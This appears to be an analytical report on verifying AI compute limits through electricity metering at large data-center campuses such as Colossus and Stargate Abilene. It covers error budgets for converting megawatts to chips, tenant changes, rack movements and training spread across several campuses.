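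360 + 500,000 − 0 − 500 = 499,860 megawatt-hours

That is an average of 694 megawatts. The narrower boundary counted only the electricity that passed through the utility's meter, which is now less than 0.1% of the total.

The most important new meter is the one on the turbines' output. Metering every generator would take 59 meters for the fleet that Cleanview counted, and xAI added and removed units every few weeks. It would be simpler to meter the power lines where they reach the data center, because there are fewer of them and the readings stay correct when xAI adds or removes a generator. But the verifier would then also have to make sure that the plant supplies nothing else.

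This is a real possibility, because xAI has bought a third building nearby, a former warehouse on the Mississippi side. Earthjustice calls it Colossus III, but SpaceX has since given the name Colossus 3 to a campus it is planning in Arizona. Because the names are ambiguous, the declaration should identify buildings by address and feeds by meter number. According to Cleanview, the old Duke site also still has high-voltage lines to a 200-megawatt TVA gas plant. The wiring diagram should include those lines even if they carry no power today.

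Gas meter readings can be used to check the electrical meters. If the turbines turn 35 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, 500,000 megawatt-hours of output require about 1.43 million megawatt-hours of gas. Suppose the gas supplier recorded 1.6 million. At the same efficiency, the turbines should have produced 560,000 megawatt-hours, so an average of 83 megawatts would be missing from the account. The operator could reply that the turbines had run at part load, where they are less efficient. An efficiency of 31 percent would explain the whole gap. The gas meter can therefore help catch a large undeclared generator, but it can't replace the meters on the output.

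The batteries also need a meter that records flows in both directions. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, battery units the size of shipping containers. Cleanview's figures for the batteries at Colossus 1 imply about 1 megawatt per unit in one place and almost 2 in another. At those rates, 720 units could deliver roughly 700 to 1,400 megawatts until they ran down. For an hour or more, they could hide a change in the chips' power demand from anyone monitoring only the turbines.

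Someone also has to sign for these readings. MZX Tech owns the data center's land, the power plant and more land in Southaven, so ownership is simpler than at Abilene, except for the turbines. In 2025 xAI was renting many of them from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and Ontiveros and colleagues describe a joint venture, just over half owned by Solaris, that was to own about 900 megawatts of them. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. An agreement could make the campus operator responsible for every generator connected to the campus, whoever owns it, so that no one would need to track these deals.

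The state line divides legal authority over the plant and the data center, though it doesn't stop power from flowing between them. Tennessee officials have no authority over a plant in Mississippi, and Mississippi's air regulator has no reason to ask how a data center in Tennessee uses the power. An international verifier dealing with the federal government could include both in one account. If the plant were across a national border, the verifier would also need the second country's consent.

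### How common on-site power is becoming

Cleanview considers xAI the first major data center developer to rely on its own generators, and says it inspired many others to do the same. Crusoe's plant for Microsoft at Abilene is one example. Gas accounts for roughly 75 percent of the power plants that US data centers are building for themselves, according to a Cleanview report cited by Floodlight. Developers mention renewables, hydrogen or nuclear power when announcing nearly all of these projects, but the renewables aren't due until 2028 or later, and the report's author considers nuclear a decade away.

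The federal government has encouraged companies to generate their own power. In March 2026, technology companies committed at the White House to paying for the electricity their data centers use, including by generating it themselves. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised President Trump that the company would supply 1.2 gigawatts as the primary power source for Colossus 2 and take the same approach at "every additional data center". SpaceX has also ordered five large gas turbines, totaling 1.9 gigawatts, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

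Campuses that start on their own power may still join the grid later. Colossus 1 started on generators and added grid power, Colossus 2 is doing the same, and SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for its Arizona campus. The period without a grid connection may last only a year or two. But Colossus 2 went from an empty warehouse to an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power in 15 months, and an agreement that relied on the utility's meter would have missed all of it.

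### What a power plant gives away

Outsiders can still detect an operator that builds its own power plant to avoid waiting for the utility, because gas turbines are large, hot and loud, and are regulated in most places. At Southaven, the turbines produced much better public evidence than a grid connection of the same size would have.

The paperwork linked the plant to the data center from the start. In documents submitted in 2025, xAI's affiliate wrote that the permanent plant's purpose was to "provide electricity to its data center located in Shelby County, Tennessee". The consultant's emails listed the turbines' models and quantities. Solaris told its investors how much capacity it had under contract, two-thirds of which was for xAI. MLGW's files were also more useful than its meter readings. In May 2025 the utility disclosed that it was studying a supply of 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts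 for Tulane Road, which was a good indication of the campus's eventual size more than a year before the campus reached it.

Thermal images give outsiders evidence about use that they usually lack. On October 31, 2025, at least five of the smaller turbines and four of the larger ones were running. At the consultant's September ratings of 16.5 and 25 megawatts, those nine could produce up to 182 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of 239 megawatts of IT power in October implies a facility capacity of 287 to 335 megawatts if peak PUE was between 1.2 and 1.4. At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the campus would have drawn between 172 and 268 megawatts. The turbines' 182 megawatts falls within that range. The comparison is rough, because more turbines may have been running and none had to be at full output, but photographs of a campus on the grid don't allow even that.

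By June 2026 Epoch AI could estimate the campus's size from its turbines as well as its cooling equipment. It calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the generators about 900. The two estimates are based on different equipment in different places, so they are more independent than most of the six estimates for Abilene. Epoch AI's published figure of 946 megawatts, which is based largely on SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, is a little above both.

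Much of this evidence depended on lawyers being able to use a public records law and journalists being able to legally fly a drone over the 114-acre site, which is mostly hidden from the road. Neither xAI nor the regulator had announced the temporary plant, and one neighbor learned of it when black fences went up across the street. In a country without such laws or a free local press, a verifier would have only satellite images and whatever access the agreement provided. The images would still show the turbines, but the emails with their model numbers would not be public.

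## How many chips does a megawatt stand for?

Meters measure energy, but the parties to an AI agreement would want to limit chips or what chips do. Converting megawatts into chips takes simple arithmetic, but somebody has to measure, declare or guess each number in it. For a large campus, one poor guess can change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips.

### From chips to megawatts

The calculation is easiest when the type and number of chips are known. Epoch AI then uses two formulas:

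IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

H100-equivalents = total 8-bit performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second)

Server power per chip is a server's rated power divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes each chip's share of the power for ordinary processors, memory and fans. Multiplying it by 1.14, the IT overhead, gives IT power, which also covers IT equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI took the 1.14 from expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 AI chips. Multiplying IT power by peak PUE gives facility power.

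The IT overhead is easy to confuse with PUE, partly because 1.14 is used as a figure for both. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centers in the United States in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centers. That PUE covers cooling and electrical losses, not switches.

The divisor in the second formula is the 8-bit speed of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, 3,958 trillion operations per second, footnoted as "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves the figure because, as far as it knows, most large training runs don't use the shortcut. The data sheet for the DGX H100, Nvidia's server with eight H100s, gives 32,000 trillion operations per second. Anyone who put that number into the formula would count the eight H100s as 16 H100-equivalents. A treaty would have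 to specify which line of the data sheet to use.

The first group of chips at Colossus 2 shows how the formulas work. SpaceX's stock market filing describes about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. On that reading, each chip accounts for about 1.9 kilowatts of server power. Multiplying 210 megawatts by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each chip performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, or 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the group totals 278,000 H100-equivalents.

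Published chip counts can be ambiguous. *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that each building at Stargate Abilene is designed for up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Read literally, that would be 50,000 racks holding 3.6 million chips, and the building's 103 megawatts would give each chip less than 30 watts. If it means 50,000 GB200s, which have two AI chips each, there would be 100,000 chips with about 1 kilowatt each, less than the 1.2 kilowatts that the chip alone is rated at. Only 50,000 single chips, at about 2.06 kilowatts each, fit the power figure. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single chips when they write this way. A verifier could use the same check to catch a large mistake in a declaration.

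### From megawatts to chips

Most operators don't publish chip counts, so Epoch AI usually has to work backwards:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of the AI chip alone, and server overhead is the ratio of the whole server's power to that of its AI chips. For a GB200 NVL72, the two overheads multiply to 1.74. Dividing the 103 megawatts of one building at Abilene by (1.2 kilowatts × 1.74) gives about 49,300 chips. Each chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the building has about 125,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 127,000 that Epoch AI publishes for it.

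Converting megawatts to chips requires knowing the type of chip. If nobody has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which companies bought which chips, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, it assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft campus that was operating by the second quarter of 2025. That is sensible for research, but an operator with something to hide could have installed a different chip.

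The whole Abilene campus has 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,175 per megawatt. Epoch AI lists the same two chip types, the B200 and the B300, at both campuses. The 5 percent difference comes mostly from the power figures, which are rounded numbers from different companies and imply slightly more power per chip at Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its estimates for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which barely changes the ratio.

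The ratio varies much more between campuses with different hardware:

| Campus | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt | Main chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | Nvidia |
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 | Nvidia |
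| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 | Older Nvidia chips |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | Amazon Trainium |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend |

New Carlisle has about 26 percent more IT power than Abilene but 20 percent less computing capacity, so an agreement that ranked campuses by megawatts would put them in the wrong order. By Epoch AI's estimates, a megawatt at Horinger supports less than 40 percent of the computing capacity of one at Abilene. A verifier that applied Abilene's ratio to Horinger would credit Huawei with about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

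### An error budget for Abilene

If meters showed Abilene's eight buildings drawing their full capacity of about 147 megawatts each, or 1,176 megawatts in total, each megawatt of facility power would stand for about 870 H100-equivalents. The following table shows how much each missing piece of information could change the count.

| Source of error | Effect in H100-equivalents | What would remove or reduce it |
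| --- | --- | --- |
| Meter error of 0.2% | 2,000 either way | A more accurate meter |
| IT overhead of 1.10 instead of 1.14 | 37,000 | Meters on the servers |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 | 173,000 | A meter on the supply to the IT equipment |
| Average draw of 60% or 80% of capacity | 307,000 | Declared capacity, checked by inspection |
| Colossus 1's mix of chips instead of Abilene's | 350,000 | A register of chips, with inspections |
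| IT power known only to within a factor of 1.4 | From 730,000 to 1.43 million in total | Metered power and a declaration |

These errors overlap, so they can't simply be added up. The last row is for someone without access to the site, who has to estimate IT power from images and documents. It applies the factor of 1.4 that covers about 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for Abilene is probably more accurate than that because Crusoe and Oracle have disclosed so much, but a verifier couldn't count on similar disclosures elsewhere.

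The error of a meter at the boundary hardly matters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent as common accuracy classes for the billing meters between regional grids. At Abilene, an error of 0.5 percent would amount to only about 5,000 H100-equivalents.

PUE is a much bigger problem. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the 1,176 megawatts of facility power would include 980 megawatts of IT power, enough for 1,212,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.4, it would include 840 megawatts, enough for 1,039,000. The published figures for Abilene imply a PUE of 1.43, so even 1.4, the higher of Epoch AI's two default values, gives a slight overcount.

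An operator could declare its PUE, but it would have a reason to overstate it. If Crusoe declared 1.5 instead of 1.43, about 40 megawatts of IT power, enough to run 49,000 H100-equivalents, would look like cooling and losses. A meter on the supply to the IT equipment would make the declaration unnecessary, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody had plugged servers into the cooling circuits.

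Power meters can't identify the type of chip, so the verifier has to get that from a register. If the verifier thought Abilene had the same mix of hardware as Colossus 1, it would expect 669,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,019,000. Inspectors could check the mix with fairly little effort by opening a random sample of racks and comparing the models and serial numbers with the register. But once the register has been checked, the verifier knows how many chips there are and no longer needs to estimate the number from megawatts. The power readings are then mainly useful for checking that the register is complete. If the IT equipment regularly drew more power than the registered chips could use, something would be missing from the register.

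### New chips on the same power

The conversion also goes out of date as newer hardware delivers more compute per watt. A DGX H100 server has a maximum power of about 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. With the IT overhead of 1.14, each H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power. At Abilene, each H100-equivalent needs about 0.81 kilowatts. A megawatt of IT power can therefore run about 690 H100s, or newer hardware equivalent to about 1,240 H100s, which is 1.8 times as much compute.

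If Abilene had opened with H100s, its 824 megawatts would have supported about 567,000 of them. Replacing them with today's chips would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents without changing the power capacity. Only the top five campuses in the table have more compute than this addition.

Most of the gain comes from the chips. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts on Nvidia's data sheet, while the chips at Abilene need about 0.47 kilowatts for the same 8-bit performance. The rest comes from lower overheads, though some of that may only reflect a change in what counts as IT power. A DGX H100 is cooled by 12 fan modules, whose power counts as IT power. A liquid-cooled server relies more on pumps and chillers outside the server, whose power counts as cooling. Parshall gets a similar result for a smaller liquid-cooled server with four newer chips, which needs roughly half as much power per H100-equivalent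 as an H100 server.

Colossus 1 is an obvious candidate for such a replacement. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 340 megawatts and its computing capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents. With Abilene's hardware, the same power would support about 420,000. The operator would probably have to replace whole servers, not just the chips. But if the new equipment used no more power than the old, the grid connection and meter could stay as they are.

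This is awkward for any agreement that states its limit in megawatts. To keep Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100-equivalents after the change, the parties would have to cut its allowance from 340 megawatts to about 223. They would have to adjust the allowance again for each new generation of chips, and agree each time on how much better the new chips are.

The choice of unit affects that comparison too. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 give a GB300 processor the same 8-bit performance as the older GB200, so replacing a GB200 with a GB300 would not change the count of H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI notes that answering users' questions often involves numbers less precise than 8 bits, and H100-equivalents don't measure how fast a chip handles those.

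### Capacity, power and computation

All the figures so far describe installed capacity, the computation the chips could do if they all ran at maximum speed. The power a campus draws and the computation it performs are separate quantities, and neither is proportional to the number of chips.

Servers rarely draw their rated power, even when busy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from one eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with a cloud company's published data from larger training runs. Even the most intensive jobs averaged no more than 76 percent of the rated 10.2 kilowatts. Estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27 to 37 percent, while a model based on the number of operations each server performed was wrong by about 11 percent.

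An earlier paper on the Brookhaven measurements, *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), reports that the server drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts while training a Llama language model. The server's AI chips averaged 93 percent load, so chips can be busy nearly all the time while the server draws well below its rated power.

A verifier who assumed that servers draw their full rated power would undercount the chips. A thousand of these servers, with 8,000 chips, would draw about 7.75 megawatts while training at 76 percent of their rating. Dividing that by the rated 10.2 kilowatts per server gives 760 servers, or 6,080 chips, which is 1,920 too few.

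For a whole campus, idle time and maintenance widen the gap. If the meters at Abilene showed an average of 850 megawatts over a month, and that was the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the capacity could be about 1,060 to 1,420 megawatts. The difference between those two figures is the range of 307,000 H100-equivalents in the error budget. Using the highest hourly reading instead of the average would help, but only if the operator had run everything at once during the month. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that peak power is about 1.5 times average power for machines with both figures available.

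Chips that are switched off draw no power, so an operator could keep 100,000 spare chips in a storeroom at Abilene and no power record would show them. Power readings can therefore put an upper limit on the number of chips that are running, but not on the number that are present.

Power draw is a less direct measure of computation than of chip count. Abilene's theoretical peak is about 2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, but chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues call 50 percent of peak "realistic but optimistic". At that rate, the campus would take about 17 minutes to perform 10^24 operations, the limit for a training run in their draft treaty.

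Even a correct count of operations may not match what an operator reports. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the chips' work would be missing from an honest declaration, unless the agreement specified that repeated operations count.

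How much of this matters depends on what the parties want to limit. Baker and colleagues argue that to check a cap on how much computing capacity each party may own, a verifier needs only declarations of ownership and evidence that there are no large undeclared clusters. Such a cap doesn't depend on what the chips do or how much power they draw. A limit on the size of training runs concerns how the chips are used, so verifying it would require more than an accurate chip count.

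### Sixteen chips in a campus of a million

Scher and colleagues set their registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips, partly because of how long small clusters take to train a model. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring would begin, and two years to perform 10^24, which would be prohibited.

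Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Parshall concludes that they could not run unnoticed on a household's meter, and that a utility could usually detect them at a business with no other large load.

At Abilene, the registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 18 kilowatts of facility power, less than 0.002 percent of what the campus can draw. The meter's error of 0.2 percent is 127 times that amount, and the uncertainty about PUE is nearly 11,000 times that amount.

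Those errors are also large enough to matter for safety. A 0.2 percent meter error could hide only 2,000 H100-equivalents, but they would need less than six days to complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 operations. The uncertainty about PUE could hide 173,000, which would need just over an hour and a half.

Better meters would not close the gap. Using data from the Caltech campus, Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, 25 times better than their rating. At Abilene, the same precision could still miss about 200 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than one GB200 NVL72 rack, which counts as 182 H100-equivalents, or 11 times the threshold. The meters would also have to detect that rack while the campus's load rises and falls by many megawatts as jobs start and stop.

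Scher and colleagues don't expect power monitoring to work at this scale. They rate it very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no role at 1,000 or below. Parshall's method is for undeclared sites. Parshall leaves chips hidden inside declared data centers to future work, but expects that combining grid data with power monitoring inside those facilities could put tight limits on such chips.

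Inspectors would have to count the chips at a declared campus to find out whether any were missing. Abilene's 400,000 or so chips would fill about 5,600 racks of 72. Suppose 56 of the racks on the register, or 1 percent, were missing. They would hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents and account for about 12 megawatts at the campus boundary, a difference that a verifier could easily mistake for a week of lighter use. But inspectors who checked 300 of the listed racks at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only a single rack were missing, they would have to check about 5,300 for the same chance.

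## What can change inside a campus without showing at its boundary?

The main objection to campus accounts is that an electricity account records everything behind the meter as one load, and many changes that matter to an AI agreement can leave that load unchanged. Inspectors who checked every rack at Abilene would know how many chips were there but not who was using them or for what, and a week later some of the racks could be in another building.

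Such a change is an internal reallocation. There are four kinds:

| Change | Site meter | Images and permits | Records that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tenant | Total may shift; same customer on the bill | Nothing, unless the tenant needs new equipment | Lease or cloud contract |
| New workload | Total may shift | Nothing | Operator's job logs |
| Hardware moved between buildings | Nothing | Nothing, unless a building needs more cooling | Chip register; building meters |
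| Capacity joined by network to another campus | Little or nothing | Perhaps a trench for new fiber | Network operator's records |

If the total does change, for example because a new tenant keeps the chips busier, the verifier can see the change but not its cause.

### A new tenant at Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1. It expected to get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". SpaceX, xAI's parent company, kept the chips, and xAI's own work continued on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Musk wrote that he was comfortable with the lease because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2", as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports. Colossus 1 had therefore lost xAI's training work, at a date Musk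 didn't give, and then got a new tenant.

Neither change is visible in the satellite record. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated history of the site, is based partly on sharp images from February 11 and June 15, before and after the handover. It gives the same estimates for both dates, 340 megawatts of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents, and the only new feature it mentions is some solar panels. Earlier images of the campus did show changes in equipment. In September 2025, after some of the chillers had disappeared and while new cooling towers were still going in, Epoch AI cut its estimate to 268 megawatts, then restored the higher figure in November.

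Permits would not have revealed that xAI was renting chips to Anthropic, because the rental changed neither the turbines nor their owner. The utility's records might have shown a change in consumption. Axios cites a report by The Information that xAI had been using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, though it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from idle chips and how much from inefficient use. If many chips were idle, the load probably rose when Anthropic arrived. But the load would also have risen if xAI had found more work for the chips itself, and xAI would have been the customer on the bill in both cases.

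The change became public because the companies chose to announce it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) notes that they did not disclose the terms on May 6. The terms became public two weeks later because SpaceX was about to sell shares and included them in its S-1, a stock market filing. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the passage on the deal. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The agreements cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, although Anthropic's announcement mentioned only Colossus 1.

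SpaceX likes the arrangement because it brings in money from unused chips while still permitting "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives", according to the filing, as reported in Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Colossus 1 could therefore go back to training xAI's models within a few months, and satellite images would again not show the change.

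Colossus 2 is harder to account for because several companies use it at once. Epoch AI lists three users, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. It estimates the campus's capacity partly from images, but it knows the users only from company disclosures. SpaceX says in its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, that it is training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and may develop jointly owned models with Cursor on its own chips. The public record doesn't show how the three companies divide the campus. A verifier who measured all the electricity crossing the boundary still couldn't tell whether Anthropic was using a tenth of the chips or most of them.

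Whether the lease matters depends on what the agreement limits. It would be irrelevant under a cap on each site's total capacity, because Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100-equivalents before the lease and has 276,000 now. Replacing the chips with newer ones on the same power supply would matter. The lease would matter under a cap on the capacity each company may use, because it moved all 276,000 from xAI's account to Anthropic's. It could also matter under a limit that covered only training. Business Insider reports that Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, said the company would use Colossus for inference, which means running finished models for users. A training limit might therefore have stopped applying to the campus in May, and it could apply again without any construction.

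### Telling the verifier about tenants

The simplest remedy is to make the operator report a new tenant before the tenant gets access. The notice would give the tenant's name, its share of the capacity, the dates and the general type of work. The 90-day register updates in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be too slow to track changes of tenant. If SpaceX had filed an update on May 5, the next one would not have been due until August, about two months after Anthropic probably started using the chips.

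Operators already have most of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power should keep records for regulators, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These companies know whom they bill and have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computing a job used. The same information would not show what a customer trained on or whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Checking that currently requires access to the customer's code and data.

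The United States began to require something similar under a 2023 executive order, which called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It would not have covered the Colossus 1 lease, because both companies are American.

A notice rule also has to cover companies that use their own chips. When xAI moved its training from one campus to the other, it had no customer to report. Heim and colleagues say that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its computing as internal. Notices are easier to check when the tenant is an outside company, because the verifier can ask both sides. If SpaceX declared that Anthropic had all of Colossus 1 and Anthropic declared half, at least one of the declarations would be wrong.

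### The same chips, a different job

A tenant can also switch chips between inference and training every day. Semafor reports that Anthropic's Claude models run on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in Project Rainier, a cluster spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips do inference. In the evening, Anthropic uses some of them for training runs, then pauses the runs during the day when users need the chips.

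Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents. If a third of them trained a model for eight hours each night at half their peak speed, and answered questions during the day, they would perform almost 8 × 10^24 training operations a night. That is nearly eight times the draft treaty's limit for a whole training run.

Permits and images would be the same for both jobs. The site meter might show a difference, but operators have their own reasons to smooth out the load. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes software that gives chips extra work during quiet periods, chips that limit their own power, and on-site energy storage that masks the remaining swings. Microsoft uses these methods to protect the grid, but they also make the meter readings less informative.

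Building meters and tenant notices don't help much here, because neither the building nor the tenant has changed. The verifier needs evidence about the computation itself. Under the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, the verifier could rerun parts of a declared job and check whether the results match. The tenant would have to hand over code and data for this. The rerun would therefore have to happen in a data center that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

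### Moving racks, and how nuclear inspectors limit what they miss

The third kind of reallocation is physical. Suppose Oracle moved 10,000 chips, about 139 racks, from Building 3 at Abilene to empty space in Building 7. At full power, the chips and their cooling need about 29 megawatts. The move would shift that load from one building to the other without changing the reading at the substation.

Nuclear accounting has the same limitation. Operators don't report movements inside a material balance area as transfers, so the size of the area determines how much can move without a report. If inspectors split a plant into two areas, moving a container from one to the other counts as a transfer and has to appear in both accounts.

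Splitting up a campus works the same way. Abilene suits this because its eight buildings are essentially the same, each with 103 megawatts of IT power. Giving each building its own account within the site's account would require a meter on each building's feeder, the cable that supplies it. Oracle's move would then appear as a drop in one account and a rise in another. The verifier could also compare the buildings and, if seven averaged 100 megawatts and the eighth averaged 125, send inspectors to the eighth first.

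The building meters, together with losses and any other loads, also have to add up to the total at the campus boundary. If the outer meters recorded an average of 820 megawatts and the eight building meters 790, 30 megawatts would be unaccounted for. Transformer losses of half a percent would explain only about 4 megawatts. The rest might supply a cooling plant with its own feeder or an undeclared building.

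Building meters still can't show whether chips have moved or just become busier. The same drop and rise would appear if 10,000 chips in Building 3 went idle while 10,000 in Building 7 started work. Meters also can't separate tenants that share a building, as may happen at Colossus 2. If a company's software assigns each job to whatever chips are free, there may be no cable that supplies only one tenant.

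The nuclear comparison has a more basic weakness. Inspectors can usually tolerate movements inside a material balance area because their main worry is that uranium will leave it, and the next count should reveal a loss. A prohibited training run can take place entirely inside a campus and leave every chip in its rack, so the next count would not reveal it. The closest nuclear equivalent is a plant that enriches uranium to a higher level than it has declared. Inspectors take samples at enrichment plants as well as accounting for the material.

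Chips can also leave the campus without appearing in an electricity account, because the meters measure only power. A verifier would have to watch the loading docks and gates together with the operator and check the serial numbers of everything that leaves against the register. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose would help.

This would be tedious at a busy campus. Builders' trucks come and go for years, and broken hardware has to go out for repair. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, assumes in its simulations of large clusters that each chip is interrupted once a year. For Abilene's 400,000 chips, that would be about 1,100 interruptions a day. If only one in a hundred required a new chip, 11 chips would pass through the gates in each direction every day, and each would need an entry in the register.

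### Two campuses, one training run

Two campuses can work as one computer without any chips moving. Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta started operating in October 2025, and a dedicated fiber network links it to the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, several states away. A Microsoft manager describes the result in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft says it spread the work out because of where it could get land and power. The power shortage that makes large campuses conspicuous therefore also encourages companies to train on several of them at once.

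Large training runs usually divide the data among groups of chips. Each group processes its portion, then all the groups combine their results and update the model before starting the next step. One slow connection can leave every other chip waiting, so Microsoft uses dedicated cables. It has 120,000 miles of them, some new and some bought years ago, and a verifier who looked for fresh trenches would miss the older ones.

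Microsoft names the campuses but not a model that it has trained across them. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in multiple data centers, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes groups of 8,960 chips "distributed across multiple datacenters" that trained synchronously. Neither paper gives the locations, so some of those data centers could be next to each other. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers, but notes that the distances between them are not public.

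Separate power accounts for Atlanta and Wisconsin could both be accurate without showing any link between the two campuses. Suppose an agreement limited each training run to 10^27 operations, and the verifier could convert power into operations without error. Atlanta has an estimated 769,000 H100-equivalents, so at half its peak speed it would take about nine days to perform 6 × 10^26 operations. If a second campus of the same size did as much for the same model, the run would be 20 percent over the limit, even though each campus's total would be 40 percent below it. The verifier would have to know about the link to realise that the two totals should be added.

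Newer training methods need much less of a link. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare how far each copy has moved:

combined change = average of (old parameters − each group's new parameters)

A second calculation uses this combined change to update the shared model, and the groups continue from there. If they communicate every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* also removes the need for groups to wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, weights each update based on how much data its group has processed, and lets late groups catch up. Two campuses' power draw would then not have to rise and fall together, so a verifier could not rely on matching patterns to find a shared run.

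*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over ordinary internet links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It did as well on standard tests as a model trained in a single data center. The model was small by current standards, and the paper's largest clusters, of up to 2.4 million chips, were only simulated. Even so, the result makes it harder to define a campus by its fast links.

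Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that it can still answer questions in text but can't take part efficiently in a larger training run. A rough calculation suggests that this could work even against DiLoCo. At 16 bits per parameter, a full copy of the 12-billion-parameter model is 192 gigabits, which takes between 38 and 96 seconds to send over those links. Sending out 100,000 words of text a second requires only about 5 megabits per second. At that limit, sending one copy of the model would take more than ten hours. Compression would shorten this, and a group that produced video would need a far higher limit. But unlike a power meter, the limit would directly restrict the connection that lets two campuses operate as one.

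### What is ready, and what it would expose

The measures differ in how soon a verifier could use them and how much the operator would have to reveal. The ratings for the last five come from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues.

| Measure | What it helps with | Readiness | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meters on building feeders | Power shifted between buildings | Standard equipment | Each building's load over time |
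| Tenant notices | New tenants | Providers have the data | Customers' names and shares |
| Chip counts and cameras | Moved or missing chips | Possible now, with physical access | The inside of the building |
| Limits on data links | Joined campuses | Small changes to existing technology | Network layout, but no code |
| Network taps | Workloads | Unsolved technical and security problems | Data passing between chips |
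| Re-running parts of a job | Workloads | Needs a data center both sides trust | Code, models and data |
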